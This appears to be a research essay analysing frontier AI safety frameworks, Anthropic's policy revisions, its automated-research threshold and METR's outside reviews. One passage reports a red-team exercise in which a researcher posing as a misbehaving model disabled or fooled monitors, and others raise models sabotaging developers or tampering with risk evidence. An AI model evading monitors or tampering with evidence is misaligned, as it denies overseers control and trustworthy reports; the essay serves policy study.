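Their detailed scores help distinguish between stating the result that security must achieve and listing the measures, both of which can count as "specifying safeguards". G42 scored 90% for its security standards because it states which attackers its security must stop. OpenAI scored 40% for its measures but 10% for its standards, because it never states how much security would be enough. Amazon led on measures with 74% because it spent almost three pages describing its existing infrastructure, including the encryption it uses, though this description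 tells readers little about the next threshold.

For deployment, no company set a measurable standard, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Safeguards against losing control of a model scored lowest, with a median of 6%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described plans to develop these safeguards, but did not make clear whether they had to be ready before a model came close to the dangerous capability. This fits the earlier argument that evidence of alignment is the hardest thing to define in advance. The lack of a measurable standard for misuse is harder to excuse, since testers can already measure how often they break a model's safeguards.

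Stelling and colleagues also thought less of the halt commitments that METR counted. No company scored above 50% for a clear policy of stopping development when its safeguards fall short, and most scored 25% or less. Meta, for instance, will stop at its critical threshold only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it might not have to stop if a rival's model were equally dangerous. This result is more worrying than the low marks for detail, because a halt is what protects the public when safeguards are undefined.

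The scores are based on the assumption that companies should specify safeguards in advance. Someone who thinks companies should wait could accept the study's description of the policies but reject its scores. Simeon Campos, who criticised Anthropic's policy in 2023, co-wrote the method, and SaferAI helped to write G42's policy, which came third. The scores also cover only what companies have published, so a company with detailed internal plans for its next threshold would get no credit for them.

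### The European rule and METR's example

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define tiers for each severe risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds" but do not have to.

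The European rule requires a company to define a tier beyond the capabilities it already has, but does not by itself require the company to specify safeguards for that tier. OpenAI's Critical level would count as an unreached tier even though OpenAI has not specified the safeguards for it.

In METR's example framework, written for an imaginary developer that wants to follow the Code, the developer promises always to have at least one tier beyond its models' current capabilities and to describe the safeguards needed at each tier. A model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, attack problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must have security that meets RAND's Level 3. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced cyber abilities, monitor for criminal use,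 and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

The tier for automated AI research relies more on judgment. It begins when a model reaches a similar eight-hour mark on machine learning projects or more than doubles researchers' speed. Before using such a model internally, the company must make a safety case that the model will not sabotage the company or cause an unsafe acceleration in AI progress. A governance board and an outside organisation must both approve the case. Like Google DeepMind's policy, METR's example leaves some of the substance unspecified, but it sets a deadline for the safety case and gives the outside organisation a veto. Christiano asked for something similar in 2023, when safeguards were too uncertain to describe.

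The example also has the developer forecast when it will pass the highest tier it has reached, giving early, middle and late estimates with reasons. The purpose is to get safeguards ready in time. A company that expects to cross a threshold in six months but needs two years to secure its weights would have to state both facts in the same document.

This is METR's most detailed published example of a policy that defines safeguards before they are needed, but it is weak evidence of what METR wants. The requirement to cover a tier not yet reached comes from the EU. METR writes that the example "does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal safety framework", and warns that the listed safeguards may not be sufficient. The choice of safeguards is better evidence of METR's view because, as METR points out, the Code does not prescribe them. METR named concrete measures for misuse and theft.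 For automated research, it combined measures with a reviewed argument.

METR's example gives the least detail where leading companies most needed help. A developer whose models have already reached the biological weapons tier must add a second tier, which METR suggests could cover models able to raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. METR mentions the second tier only in a bracketed note and lists no safeguards for it.

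## What happened as models neared the undefined levels

Anthropic is the clearest test of iterative definition because it promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and it has since reached ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company withdrew that promise on 31 March 2025, dropping its commitment to write the next level's tests before building models at the current one. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it released its first models with ASL-3 safeguards. GovAI observes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

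### What version 3.0 did with the higher levels

For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list alone.

Most of the demanding safeguards are on the industry list. A developer whose models could automate AI research should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing them. Anthropic expects this to require security at about RAND's Level 4. The developer should also be able to stop malicious insiders, including its chief executive, and show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training. AI systems may by then be doing much of the risk analysis, so the developer should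 consider whether they have tampered with the evidence.

This account is fuller than the ASL-4 sketch of 2023. It names the attackers and the results that safeguards must achieve, but leaves the methods mostly open because Anthropic now considers lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". Iterative definition therefore produced something like a definition, but Anthropic published it in the same document in which it stopped promising to meet the standard.

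Anthropic also dropped its commitment to halt. It had described version 2.2 as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and GovAI points out that this language is gone. Two narrower promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. In April, version 3.1 added that the company might also pause in other cases.

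METR's 2023 clause about rivals was an exception that a developer had to invoke publicly. Anthropic has made a similar clause its normal rule and kept part of the disclosure requirement. If the industry's risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, it must publish the comparison and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

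Two kinds of document are supposed to make up for the lost commitments. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, on which Anthropic says it will grade itself. Risk reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. They must also discuss whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds and whether it meets the industry standard for each one, so the company has to disclose any shortfall.

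### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended the change at length. GovAI reports that Karnofsky stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, considered RAND's highest security level impossible at present, and thought sufficient regulation unlikely. He also conceded that the move away from implied promises to pause was the biggest change in the new version.

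Anthropic had another reason, which counts against defining expensive safeguards in advance at all. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This problem arises because the developer judges its own models, and it would be much smaller if an outside body decided when a model had crossed a threshold.

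In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund moved from a negative first reaction to a fairly positive one. They thought that dropping the halt commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, though it also supports the earlier doubts about halt commitments.

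Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first, but wrote in August, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that this scepticism had been a mistake because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things that it did not have to. Mowshowitz's praise depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. One of the disclosures was a lapse in safeguards that the company had already defined. The filters that block help with biological weapons were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

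Chris Painter of METR, commenting on version 3.0 in TIME magazine, said that Anthropic was moving to triage because methods for assessing and mitigating risk were not keeping up. Painter was describing the state of the science and did not fault Anthropic for leaving ASL-4 undefined, so the comment does not establish METR's view of iterative definition.

The explanation probably differs between safeguards. For evidence of alignment, the missing science is enough to explain the gap. For security, competition explains more, because Anthropic knew roughly what it would need but was unwilling to bear the cost alone. Deferral probably also contributed, because it meant Anthropic's engineers started later.

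### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how iterative definition works when a capability arrives quickly. The company reworded it several times.

| Policy version | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and dramatically accelerating the scaling of AI |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
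| 3.4 (July 2026) | Either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

If a model reached the first level, the 2025 wording required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. GovAI notes that version 3.0 removed this requirement and instead recommended that the industry make a similar argument.

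The July version is the most exact. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. This is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it merely expects the doubling.

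Anthropic revised the wording partly to clarify that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The threshold is meant to mark the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

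METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning on this risk in a May review of the February risk report. Anthropic had concluded in the report that catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but thought the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a no, and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

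The next risk report came out in August and covered models up to 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its progress by less than a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Even so, Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

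METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true, because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the danger is high. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

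By autumn, capabilities were probably advancing faster. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic found that they were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement, and the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

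The safeguards that apply now are the ones Anthropic listed as its own plans. It will run "moonshot" security projects, log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and systematically assess its models' alignment. It also aims to make its internal testers better at breaking its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. Level 4 security and the strong safety argument remain recommendations. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

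The declaration has not triggered a halt. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, which it is unlikely to have. Its policy also requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed this threshold. Anthropic has so far named no such model, so it is uncertain whether this requirement applies.

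Anthropic's claim about incentives fits what happened. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant stopping, the company declared the threshold met based on a forecast. The same change also made the declaration matter much less. However, Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes slow down without a rule. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026.

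### METR's turn to outside assessment

METR's work has moved away from the content of policies. In late 2025, it planned its work around measuring capabilities, assessing risk and studying how well developers can monitor AI systems (METR, 2025). The last entry on company policies in METR's *Updates* is the December 2025 comparison. The 2026 entries include four reviews of Anthropic's risk documents and tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring.

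METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, piloted a broader kind of assessment by examining the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. METR (2026) also described in a progress report how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once. A written standard cannot reveal this kind of weakness in monitoring, which is one of the safeguards Anthropic now relies on.

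On 14 October, METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's November reviews apply the transparency terms, which let Anthropic redact non-public information and let METR disclose that information was redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

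METR has not said whether these assessments are meant to replace safeguards defined in advance, but it is more likely that they complement them. METR could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold in July only because Anthropic had written one down, and an assessor who finds safeguards inadequate needs a standard to judge them by. Periodic assessment also covers what a policy written years earlier will have missed. But it looks mainly at existing models, and a review published four months after the fact gives engineers no time to prepare.

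Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that talk of auditing and verification was "putting the cart before the horse", since there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra said companies should first make their evidence public so that researchers can develop standards from it. This is an argument for setting the final standard for loss of control later.

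### Whether METR is independent enough

Outside assessment can partly replace written commitments only if the assessor is able to resist the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) firmly concluded that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei's proposal in September to embed evaluators such as METR in AI companies, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

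Anthropic's policy partly addresses the point about personal ties. For a formal external review, neither the reviewers nor their managers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there, but friendships are allowed.

METR's other reply is to disclose the terms of each review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The terms had more effect in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on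 the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers.

METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public, over the February report's evidence and again over the July models, which is evidence against the idea that it merely approves what it is shown. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR can tell the public that a company's safeguards are inadequate but cannot make the company stop. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has rarely required Anthropic to stop either.
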